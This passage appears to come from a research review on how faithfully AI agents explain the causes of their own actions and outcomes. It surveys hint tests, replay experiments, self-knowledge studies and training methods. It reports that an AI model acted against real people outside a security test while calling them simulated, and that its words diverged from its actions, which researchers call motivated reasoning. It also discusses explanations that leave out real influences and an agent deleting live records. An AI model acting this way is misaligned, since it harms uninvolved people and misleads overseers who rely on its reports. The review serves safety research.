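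A hint test is a special case of comparing what influenced a model's answer with what the model mentions, in which the tester chooses a factor that the model has some reason not to admit to. For example, a note next to a question might suggest that the answer is B, and the model might switch from A to B. If its explanation argues for B only on other grounds, it has left out a cause. But according to Cheah and colleagues, the test by Chen, Benton and colleagues covers only cases in which the hint had influence. A model that mentioned every hint, including the ones it ignored, would therefore do well.

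These tests also produce fewer cases to score as models improve, because newer models follow misleading hints less often. When a model ignores a hint, the test cannot show whether it would have admitted to following one. The 2026 paper on NSG calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

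Testers can avoid artificial hints by comparing realistic cases that differ in one respect. Siegel and colleagues mention a study that did this for eight leading models, using decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. It found influences that the explanations left out, including race, gender and religion, and less expected ones such as fluency in Spanish and how formally an applicant wrote. The NSG study's findings were less worrying. In its income questions, misleading explanations were linked more to education and occupation than to sex or race, and the researchers attributed this to the difficulty of describing complicated reasoning. Both studies can be right, since a model may struggle to describe the features it relies on most and also leave out the ones it shouldn't be using.

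In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues removed parts of a model's chain of thought, or inserted mistakes into it, and observed whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is edited, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. This tests causal faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning affected the answer, so it doesn't work on an agent's closing report, which is written after the actions it describes. The answer may also stay the same only because the edit was unconvincing, as with the sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted.

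### When the evidence changes and the action does not

A tester can also edit the evidence behind an agent's action and see whether the action changes. The UK AI Security Institute did this after a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, while taking a security test, acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model had stated that these people were simulated. If it acted for that reason, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

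The institute published the experiment in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers took a summary of the model's work up to the crucial moment and added evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the target. As the evidence accumulated, the model increasingly answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was not part of its task. Its actions did not change, and it still went ahead in every run with all 16 pieces of evidence in place.

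When the researchers also explicitly told the model not to attack, it stopped attacking in 22 of 25 runs, so its behaviour could be changed. The evidence about the target therefore seems to have had little influence on what the model did, although it strongly affected what the model said. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap, but its size depended partly on the wording of the question.

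The answers and the actions came from separate continuations of the run, so the model's reasoning while it worked may still have described the target as simulated. The experiment shows that the model's answer to a direct question was a poor guide to its behaviour, but not that its stated reason played no part.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument about the target that they considered clearly invalid, such as treating a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that no human was involved. Every invalid argument they observed in the model's justifications supported the view that the target was simulated, the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite view. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using a form of "motivated reasoning", but they note that they had to rely heavily on text from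 the model under investigation, and that the findings come only from security tasks.

### Do these measures suit self-explanations?

These tests all compare a model's words with its behaviour, and none observes the process that produced the decision. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that many supposed tests of faithfulness actually measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could act in line with its explanation in every case tested and still have decided in some other way. It could also have decided exactly as it said but fail the test because its answers vary at random.

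The 2026 study of NSG argues that an explanation is worth having if it helps people predict what the model will do. Researchers already judge explanations of other machine-learning systems this way. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, build a simple model to approximate a complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained. The explanation counts as good if the two models' predictions match closely, even if the models work quite differently inside.

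This shows that the objection matters less for some purposes than for others, but it doesn't refute the objection, because predictions are about behaviour too. An operator who wants to avoid another deletion needs to know what the agent would do with a different settings file. The usual definitions of a cause also depend on what would happen if something changed, whatever the mechanism. An account that correctly predicts the agent's behaviour across many altered cases is good enough for that operator, but not for someone who wants to rule out a hidden motive that affects behaviour only in rare situations. NSG is an average, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

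The main dispute is then over which altered cases to use. Almost any explanation will pass if the cases are too similar to the original, but if they are too different, the predictor needs information that the explanation was not meant to cover. Choosing cases is harder for agent runs than for patients in a table, because nobody has a ready-made list of runs that differ in one or two respects.

### What has been tested on agents so far

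A literature search found no study that asks an agent which of its actions caused an outcome and then scores the answer by replaying the same run. One may exist, but the closest studies it found do only part of this.

Shah and Bonagiri and colleagues use replay to find which steps in a run mattered. Their methods could fill the influence column of a table like the one above, but they don't compare the results with the agent's own account. Smyth and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, do compare agents' accounts with records, but mainly to check whether the work was done as described. The studies of Phi-CCT and NSG score a model's own explanations by changing something and observing the result, but they cover only single answers.

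*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of an agent's individual choices. In an example from the game Crafter, the explanation claims that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritizing gathering iron. The method predicts what the agent would do in an altered situation if the claim were true, edits the game state to create that situation, and observes what the agent does. The user sees only claims that pass. This tests a stated cause, but the explanation comes from a second system and concerns why the agent acted, not what its action caused.

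Järviniemi and colleagues come closest to combining the two halves of this measurement, because they resumed an agent's run with altered evidence and also questioned the agent. But they asked it whether the target was real and whether attacking it was allowed, not which earlier action had led to the result.

Much of the other research on why agents fail is of limited help here because it relies on reading finished runs, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the correlational trap. In HORIZON, one study they discuss, a language model sorted failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven categories. One category covers failures attributed to errors that build up over an agent's history, but the researchers never resumed a run from the middle to test whether the history caused the failure. Another study, MAST, derived 14 types of failure from 150 runs and reported that failures to verify work are also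 frequent in runs that succeed. An agent that blames a missing check could therefore agree with the published label for its run and still be wrong about the cause.

The missing experiment could mostly use existing methods. A researcher could ask each agent which of its actions caused a failure, then replay the failed run with the method of Canale and Soulis. The replays would have to withhold both the cited actions and a sample of the uncited ones. If they tested only the cited actions, an agent that blamed every action would get a perfect score.

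## Does an agent know better than an observer what caused its outcome?

People tend to assume they know better than anyone else why they did something. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by comparing people's explanations of their own behaviour with outsiders' guesses. Researchers now make the same comparison with language models and have run into some of the same difficulties.

### What people know about their own reasons

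In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, which 40% chose, over the pair on the far left, which only 12% chose. When asked why, they cited qualities such as the knit. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The agent in the invented database run would resemble these shoppers if it opened the live database only because the settings file listed it first.

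An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which the 1977 paper also discusses, also questioned outsiders. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied the file, for example by saying that she was attractive or had spilled coffee, to measure how much each fact changed the ratings. The students then said how much each fact had influenced them, while other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such facts would influence a reader.

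The students' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses. The reports were accurate about what affected the ratings of intelligence, but were largely unrelated to the measured effects on the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain themselves often rely on widely shared theories about what influences what. A student who says that good grades made the applicant seem more intelligent is right, but a stranger would have said the same, so an accurate explanation is not enough to show that someone has special knowledge of themselves.

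Wilson and two colleagues found the same pattern in 1982, when students kept daily records of their moods and of possible influences such as sleep and the weather. The students were moderately accurate about what their moods depended on, but strangers guessing about students in general did about as well.

In choice-blindness experiments, people explain a choice they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings, so those details can't have been their original reason.

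Critics replied that some of these tests are unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the measured influences were differences between groups of people, and someone who read only one version of the job file had nothing to compare it with. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a task, but that asking them why afterward often leads them to infer an answer.

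Some later studies have found better self-knowledge. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment but added an interview that carefully guided participants through how they had made their choice. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps after the interview, compared with about a third without it. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) had people make many choices between options with several features, and estimated from those choices how heavily each person weighed each feature. Many participants could accurately describe how they weighed the features.

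These results are consistent if people know more about considerations they consciously weighed than about influences they never noticed. An agent's chain of thought may include the considerations it weighed. If so, an observer who can read it can know them too.

### Actors and observers

Even if people have little special insight into themselves, they might explain their own actions differently from other people's. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in the early 1970s that people tend to attribute their own actions to the situation, while observers tend to attribute the same actions to the person's character. For example, someone who arrives late might blame the traffic, while the person waiting blames carelessness. They suggested that this happens because actors know more about their circumstances and past behaviour, and because actors focus on the situation while observers focus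 on the actor.

Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found that this actor–observer asymmetry, by then a textbook finding, was close to zero on average. It did appear in some conditions, such as when people explained hypothetical events. It also appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, where actors were more likely to credit themselves than observers were to credit them. This looks more like people protecting their own image than a general difference between actors and observers.

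### One failure, two roles

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the asymmetry in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, a set of 200 records of failures that either an agent or its circumstances could plausibly have caused, such as a coding task that failed because of a bug or because of vague requirements. Half of the records involved a human and an agent, and half involved an agent that planned and another that carried out the plan.

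Each model judged every record twice, under two different system prompts (standing instructions given before a task). One told it to reflect on the failure as the agent involved, and the other told it to audit the failure from outside. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (circumstances). The table shows how many of the 100 records of each kind got a different answer when the role changed. "Excusing" means the model blamed circumstances when it was in the agent's role but blamed the agent when it was the observer. "Reverse" means the opposite.

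| Model | Human and agent: excusing | Human and agent: reverse | Two agents: excusing | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

A model that answered inconsistently at random would produce excusing changes and reverse changes equally often. Excusing changes are more common in all 12 comparisons, so the role does push answers in that direction, although GPT-5.1's difference (5 excusing changes against 1 reverse change) could be chance. Malle's analysis would also predict an asymmetry here, since all the events are hypothetical and negative.

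The models were told that they had taken the actions, but none of them had. They may just have written what a person in that position would say, so the result does not show that agents make excuses for their own failures. The benchmark also does not show which role is more accurate, because the researchers deliberately wrote records with no true answer.

They also built failures with known causes. Either the documents needed for a task were missing, which is an external cause, or they were present and the agent still got the answer wrong. Three models judged these failures as both actor and observer. They identified the cause in only 34% to 56% of cases, and their answers differed between the two roles in 18% to 53%. But the prompts described the actor as defensive and the observer as critical, so some answers may have changed just because the models were following instructions. The failures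 were built mainly to train another model to resist the effect.

Whether the other party to the failure is a human or another agent may matter more than the role. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles for 94 of the 100 records involving a human, but for only 42 of the 100 involving two agents. The two sets of records also differ in other ways that could explain the gap, but the result suggests that an agent answering to its operator may be more inclined to accept blame than to shift it.

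Models also accepted blame for mistakes they really had made. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing, then had them explain their errors. A model blamed the text or the set-up of the task in only 4 of 603 sessions.

Accepting blame was not associated with better judgement. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and words such as "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114. In one, it admitted treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Yet its judgements were also the most affected by this kind of stereotype. An agent's frankness about its mistakes is therefore not a sign of insight that operators can rely on.

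### An excuse that was not one

In the simulated supply chain that Arslan studied, agents seemed to protect their own companies. When six companies handled one step each, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents located 63.8% of the faults that entered at another company, but only 18.5% of those that entered at their own. For GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the figures were 37.2% and 6.1%.

The agents' position in the chain explains the difference. An agent at the step where a fault entered receives material that already contains the fault, so it looks for the origin in earlier steps. GPT-4.1 Mini also tended strongly to identify the first step as the cause, doing so in 95% of the episodes with a missing record.

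Such a habit can look like self-protection. Suppose faults are equally likely at steps 1 to 5, and that the agent at the faulty step and every later agent always name step 1. They would be right in one of the five cases where the fault is at the agent's own company, one for each step, and in five of the 15 cases where it is at an earlier company.

right about own company = 1 / 5 = 20%

right about other companies = 5 / 15 = 33%

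These agents would seem to shield their own companies, although their answers have nothing to do with who is responsible.

Arslan checked this with chains in which one company handled every step, so there was no other company to blame. One step after the fault, the agents' accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault had entered. At three matching positions, accuracy was 97.7%, 5.4% and 16.4% with one company, and 97.6%, 1.6% and 17.3% with three, so company boundaries made almost no difference when position was the same. Studies that compare how agents explain their own failures and others' failures need a similar control, because an agent usually sees its own actions from a different place in the sequence than others' actions.

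### Credit and blame for a shared result

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents in a game where the players' own choices helped produce the result. Two partners each chose one of nine places to gather food, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. Places with more food also carried a higher risk of a predator attack. Afterwards, each partner divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for an attack between the two of them. The study used an existing sample of 764 people and 800 agents. The agents all ran Llama-3.3-70B, with different instructions about how much risk to accept.

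On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more responsibility for successes than for failures, while agents claimed only 0.031 more. Both groups took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier place than their partner. In people, this effect was stronger after an attack than after a harvest, so cautious players passed more of the blame to bolder partners. In agents, the effect was weaker after an attack.

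One model showed a small self-serving bias about results it had helped cause, weaker than the bias in people. All the agents ran on that same older model, so the finding may not hold for other models. As with the ambiguous failures, there was no correct division of responsibility to compare the answers with.

### Errors under someone else's name

Agents may also overlook their own errors. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to reject a false statement that seems to come from another source. They planted an error such as "5 × 16 = 96" in text marked as the model's own thoughts and told the model to check the work. In other versions, they put exactly the same statement in a user message, a tool result, or a block of stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly named the error and rejected it.

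The best external label significantly raised the correction rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only among its own thoughts. It rejected it 60% of the time when a plain user message repeated the statement, and 87% of the time when the memory block repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93% with either the user message or the memory block. A tool label barely helped Llama-3.3-70B on the same problems, so presenting an error as coming from an outside source is not always enough to get a model to correct it.

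The label may not account for the whole increase. In the versions with an external source, the model saw the error twice, the second time on its own near the end of the input, but it saw the error only once in the baseline. The researchers also tested markers that set the repeated statement apart without assigning it to a source. For one model, these markers explained some of the increase, and the source label explained more. The models also often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the error, so they could do the arithmetic in those cases.

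The researchers planted the errors, so no model was correcting a mistake it had really made. But the experiment shows that a model can fail to point out an error in its own record even when it is able to recognise that error. It also suggests how an agent could accept blame quickly and still give a poor explanation. The database agent, for example, might say that it should have been more careful without noticing the line in which it opened the live database.

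### What privileged access would mean

An agent has privileged access if it knows something about its own workings that an observer with the same evidence doesn't know. The coding agents that Xu and colleagues questioned did much better than an observer, but this doesn't show privileged access, because the observer had not seen the agents' actions or their results.

A language model has no memory of an action beyond the text in its context. When it reads that text again, it computes practically the same internal numbers as when it chose the action. A fresh copy of the model with the same context can therefore explain the action as well as the agent that took it. People, by contrast, may remember things about a decision that they never wrote down. Any advantage an agent has over an observer with the same text must come from being the same model, so the natural comparison is with a different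 model that reads that text.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a study of how much explanations help predict a model's answers, which they measured with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). They replaced each model's explanation of an answer with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The predictors belonged to neither family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
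|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But the substitutes, written by outsiders who saw only the question and the answer, still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain.

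Part of the remaining advantage may come from the chain of thought that most of these models write before answering, which the outsiders did not see. The Gemma 3 models do not write one and still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five.

### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found much larger differences after training. In the task closest to explaining an agent's choice, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". An explainer model then predicted whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and one of Llama-3.1-8B as explainers, using records of Qwen3-8B's actual behavior.

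With training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right only 8.9% of the time and rarely said that removing the hint would change anything. Even if models have this kind of access, they do not necessarily use it when asked to explain themselves.

Another task makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B won simply because it learns such tasks better. In that task, the explainers described what kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 against 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. In both tasks, the model explaining itself did better. Llama-3.1-8B also described its own patterns slightly better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did.

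However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0 on Llama-3.1-8B's patterns, as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their internal numbers resembled those of the model they were explaining. Llama-3.1-8B's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come more from similarity than from self-knowledge in the ordinary sense. The explainers were also copies that had been trained further, while the model they explained was left unchanged.

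Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found no consistent advantage for the agent over an observer. They asked models questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, and compared the replies with what the models did. Even strong models made simple mistakes. On one arithmetic problem, a misleading addition to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, although the model had said its answer would stay the same.

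The researchers then trained models to predict how often a change would alter an answer, and had them make predictions about one another. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the model predicting itself did better. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

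### Separating access from ability

A strong model may explain a weaker one better than the weaker one explains itself, even if both have privileged access. To separate access from ability, researchers must have each model explain both itself and the other. These invented scores show how the calculation works.

| Explainer | Explaining model A | Explaining model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 |
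| Model B | 65 | 75 |

Model B explains A better than A does, which looks like evidence against privileged access. But B is better at explaining in general. Averaging the two advantages of self over other cancels both the explainers' abilities and the difficulty of each model:

own-model advantage = ((60 − 65) + (75 − 50)) / 2 = 10

Being the same model adds 10 points here, although A's own score doesn't show it. So Llama could have some access to itself even though Qwen predicts it successfully. An operator would still do better by asking the stronger model.

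A positive result can have other causes too. When a model is asked how it would answer an altered question, it may just answer that question and report the answer. It then relies on its own habits, which another model lacks, without examining its original decision. An operator could get the same information more reliably by giving the model the altered question several times.

The clearest evidence that a model has access to its own workings would be a correct report of something that leaves no trace in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal numbers to represent a particular concept, and the model sometimes noticed. Nobody could have learned of the change from the conversation beforehand, so general competence is a poor explanation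 for the successes. But a model that notices an added concept may still not know why it chose an action.

The survey also reports evidence against privileged access. In one study, models judged their own sampling temperature (how randomly the software selects tokens) no better than they judged that of other models. In another, tools that read a model's internal numbers gave no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting what the model would do in altered situations. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. The experiments with swapped explanations and trained explainers are consistent with this.

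### Knowing the choice and knowing its effect

The comparisons between self and other mostly concern single decisions, such as an answer to a question about a patient or a multiple-choice problem. Zeng and colleagues built some longer cases by replaying conversations with a change partway through and asking the model to predict the score a judge would give its later behaviour. However, they used these cases for training, and compared models with one another on single prompts.

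Even the longer cases concern what a model would do next, while an outcome also depends on things outside the model. In the database run, privileged access might help the agent explain why it opened the live database, since the choice came from its own computations. It would not help the agent tell whether its deletion command removed any customer records, because another program might already have removed them. An observer with row counts from before and after the command could answer that better than an agent that never saw them.

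The same is true of the two sub-agents that deleted the records at the same moment. Sub-agent A could know exactly why it sent its command, but it couldn't know what sub-agent B was doing, so it could still be wrong to say that the records would have survived without that command.

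## Can agents be made to explain outcomes more accurately?

Researchers have tried to make explanations more accurate in three ways. They have trained the model that writes the explanation, used simulation to work out the explanation instead of asking a model for it, and checked the finished report against the log.

### Training a model to name what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to mention a factor in their explanations if it had changed their answer and to leave it out otherwise. The factor was either a single adjective or adverb inserted into the question, or somebody's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

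Training on one question works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question. In a separate conversation, it answers the same question with the factor added.
2. If the two answers differ, the factor had influence.
3. In a new conversation, the model sees the altered question and its own answer, and writes 16 explanations.
4. A word search determines which explanations mention the factor.
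5. An explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions a factor that had influence or omits one that did not. Otherwise it earns 0.
6. A reinforcement-learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes the better explanations in the group more likely in future.

GRPO scores each explanation against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

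Suppose the teacher's opinion changed the answer, and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those four get an advantage of 1.73 and the other 12 get −0.58. If none mentions the teacher, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Half of the training examples had a factor with influence and half did not, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the factor. The table gives the correlation between influence and mention (Phi-CCT) before and after training, for new questions from the training datasets and for two other datasets.

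| Model | Factor | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Inserted word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 | Inserted word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains were large on familiar kinds of questions. On other datasets, the models became better at reporting the influence of an opinion, but their scores for inserted words stayed close to zero.

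Training on one kind of factor did little to improve scores on the other. The main exception was Llama 3.1, whose score for inserted words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues see this as a hint that the model learned a general rule about disclosing influences. However, their argument assumes the skill carried over from inserted words to opinions, and their results table shows the reverse.

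### Self-knowledge or a better form of words?

A model could improve on this test without learning anything about how it decides. Because the added opinion always favours a wrong answer, a model that agrees with it has usually changed its answer. The model could therefore simply mention the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. Any observer who saw the question and the answer could apply the same rule. No such rule exists for inserted words, which may be why that training did not carry over to other datasets. Cheah and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to train a different model on the same examples, as in the work on trained self-explainers, and see whether it does equally well.

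Some of the improvement may also come from changes in wording. In one example, the word "smilingly" changed Qwen3's answer. Before training, Qwen3 explained that the second statement introduced the idea of smiling, but the word search did not count this as a mention of "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen3 gave much the same explanation but used the word "smilingly", and received the reward.

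A separate experiment shows that detecting an influence and disclosing it are different skills. Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their answer. When the factor was an inserted word, the correlation between Qwen3's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But the trained models still tended to leave the factor out when they explained an answer.

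The labels may also be out of date, because the researchers recorded which factors influenced a model's answers before training it, and training may change how it answers. A word that changed the original model's answer might not change the trained model's. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's answers or the original model's, so it's unclear how well the trained models describe their current behaviour.

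Training took about 60 hours per model on a single graphics card. Each model needs its own examples, because a word that influences one model may not influence another. For an agent, producing the labels would take far more computation than the training. If each of 6,000 examples needed 20 replays, the researchers would have to run 120,000 partial trajectories, and some of the labels would go out of date as the agent changed.

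This kind of training mainly addresses whether the stated reason for a choice is the real one. So far it has been applied to single answers from models with 8 billion parameters. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no factor. Cheah and colleagues warn that these shorter explanations may leave out context that people need.

### Training on failures with known causes

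Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark of ambiguous failures, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on failures whose causes are known. They did this to make its verdicts depend less on whether it answers in the role of the agent or of an outside auditor. They call the resulting model ReTAS.

The failures came from a simple system, built on another model, that looked up evidence and used it to answer a question. Missing evidence counted as an external cause, and answering wrongly despite having enough evidence counted as an internal one. The training data also included correct answers.

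GPT-5.1 wrote worked examples in three parts. Each one began with a biased first reaction, such as an agent blaming missing documents, then checked that reaction against the evidence and ended with a verdict. For every question there were two examples, one that began defensively and one that began critically, and both reached the same verdict. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate these examples. Li and colleagues then trained it further with GRPO:

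reward = 1 × correct format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer

ReTAS identified the cause in 71.2% of cases on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data, compared with 51.2% for the untrained model. On Spider, where the system writes database queries, it scored 61.4%, compared with 33.0%. Most of the gain came from imitation training, which had already raised the scores to 67.7% and 61.2% before the reinforcement learning stage, GRPO. On FinQA, GRPO did more to reduce excuses, meaning cases where the model blamed circumstances when it was the agent but blamed the agent when it was the auditor. These fell from 12.4% to 5.4%.

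The Spider result is less impressive than it looks because 672 of the 1,034 cases in the evaluation set were correct answers with no failure to explain. If the accuracy figure covers the whole set, a model that always replied "correct" would have beaten ReTAS with a score of 65.0%. On FinQA, always giving the most common label would have scored only 42.1%. ReTAS scored higher than that, so it clearly learned something from the FinQA data.

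ReTAS judges another system's failures, so its scores don't measure how well a system explains its own. It learns to check the evidence before assigning blame, which could help an agent notice an important cause outside its own actions. But it only chooses between three labels. In the invented database run, the correct label would be "internal", which wouldn't tell the operator which step to fix. Li and colleagues leave long-horizon planning to future work.

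### Computing the explanation by simulation

A program can simulate what else might have happened and build an explanation from the results, instead of asking the agent for its reasons. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for self-driving cars with a system called CEMA, described in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*.

In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car moves to the left lane. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have continued. The car changes lanes in only some of them.

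CEMA then produces two kinds of answer. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares the average results with and without it:

effect on travel time = average time with the lane change − average time without it

If the car took 12 seconds on average in the simulations with a lane change and 17 seconds in those without (invented numbers), the effect is −5 seconds, and CEMA outputs that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. To find what prompted the lane change, CEMA fits a statistical model that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car changes lanes. It then gives the behaviour that best predicts the lane change as the cause, which in this example is that the other vehicle is slower. A rule-based program turns the result into a sentence, which avoids the risk of a language model adding unsupported details.

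CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four scenarios tested. It still found the main causes when the researchers added irrelevant traffic, up to 20 vehicles in one scenario. In a survey of 200 people, its explanations scored about as well as the best ones that other participants had written, which shows that they were plausible. A reason to think they are also faithful is that CEMA simulates the car's decisions with the same planning software that drives the car.

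An explanation of this kind can only be as good as its simulator. Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA's results barely changed when they made its predictions of other vehicles less accurate. But they did this by spreading probability more evenly over behaviour the simulator already included, so the test doesn't show what happens when the simulator leaves out the behaviour that mattered.

CEMA also relies on correlations across the simulations. If the other vehicle always brakes before it turns, the simulations can't show whether the braking or the turning made the car change lanes. To find out, someone has to vary one at a time.

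### Letting a language model question the simulator

A later system, AXIS, allows such changes. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a driving simulator and four commands, which let it add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves, or look up what one was doing. After each simulation, the model reads the result and drafts an explanation. It stops when it decides it has enough information, or after ten rounds, and then writes a final version.

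In a scenario like the one above, GPT-4.1 without the simulator wrote that the other vehicle had moved ahead and made room for the lane change. With the simulator, it correctly wrote that the car had changed lanes to avoid being slowed down.

The researchers tested five language models, all since superseded, on ten scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5; no people rated the explanations. Using the simulator raised the average rating by 0.23 to 0.64 points. However, the comparison favours AXIS, because the researchers counted, for each question, the draft that Claude 3.5 had rated best for correctness and preference, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt.

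A simulator also can't help if the model never runs the relevant simulation. When a scenario included a vehicle that drove irrationally, the language models seemed to assume that every vehicle followed the rules, and they never simulated one that didn't. They also handled hidden vehicles badly.

AXIS has a language model write the final explanation, which brings back some of the problems that simulation was meant to avoid. At one point Llama 3.3 70B based its explanation only on the latest of its simulations. AXIS does not check the final text against the simulation results.

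### Showing what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) describes a way to explain agents' choices with pictures. The researchers' agents learned to make coffee in a simple video game. Each agent also learned a world model, which predicts how an action will change the game. The researchers added a second model that works backwards from an action the user would have preferred and its result. It generates an image of how the game should have looked beforehand for the agent to choose that action.

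The researchers then removed, moved or blocked objects in the game so that the agents failed. They showed 70 people videos and snapshots of the failures and asked what had changed. Participants who also saw the generated images were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the others, and took no longer to answer. Random guessing would have been right one time in 16.

The researchers deliberately trained the agents on only one layout of the game so that they would be easily confused. The generated images probably looked much like that layout, so participants may have found the change just by comparing the images with the changed game. A plain picture of the original game might have helped just as much. The study measured whether people could find the change, but not whether the agent would have behaved as the user wanted in the situation shown.

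This method can reveal causes in the agent's surroundings that a list of the agent's actions would leave out, but it does not show which of those actions caused the failure.

### Simulation for agents built on language models

Most agents built on language models have no ready-made simulator like the ones for driving. The nearest equivalent is to replay the agent in a copy of its environment. A program could then write the explanation from the replays. For the database run, the explanation might read, "The customer records survived in 13 of 20 runs when the agent chose a database again, and in all 20 when it was stopped from deleting anything."

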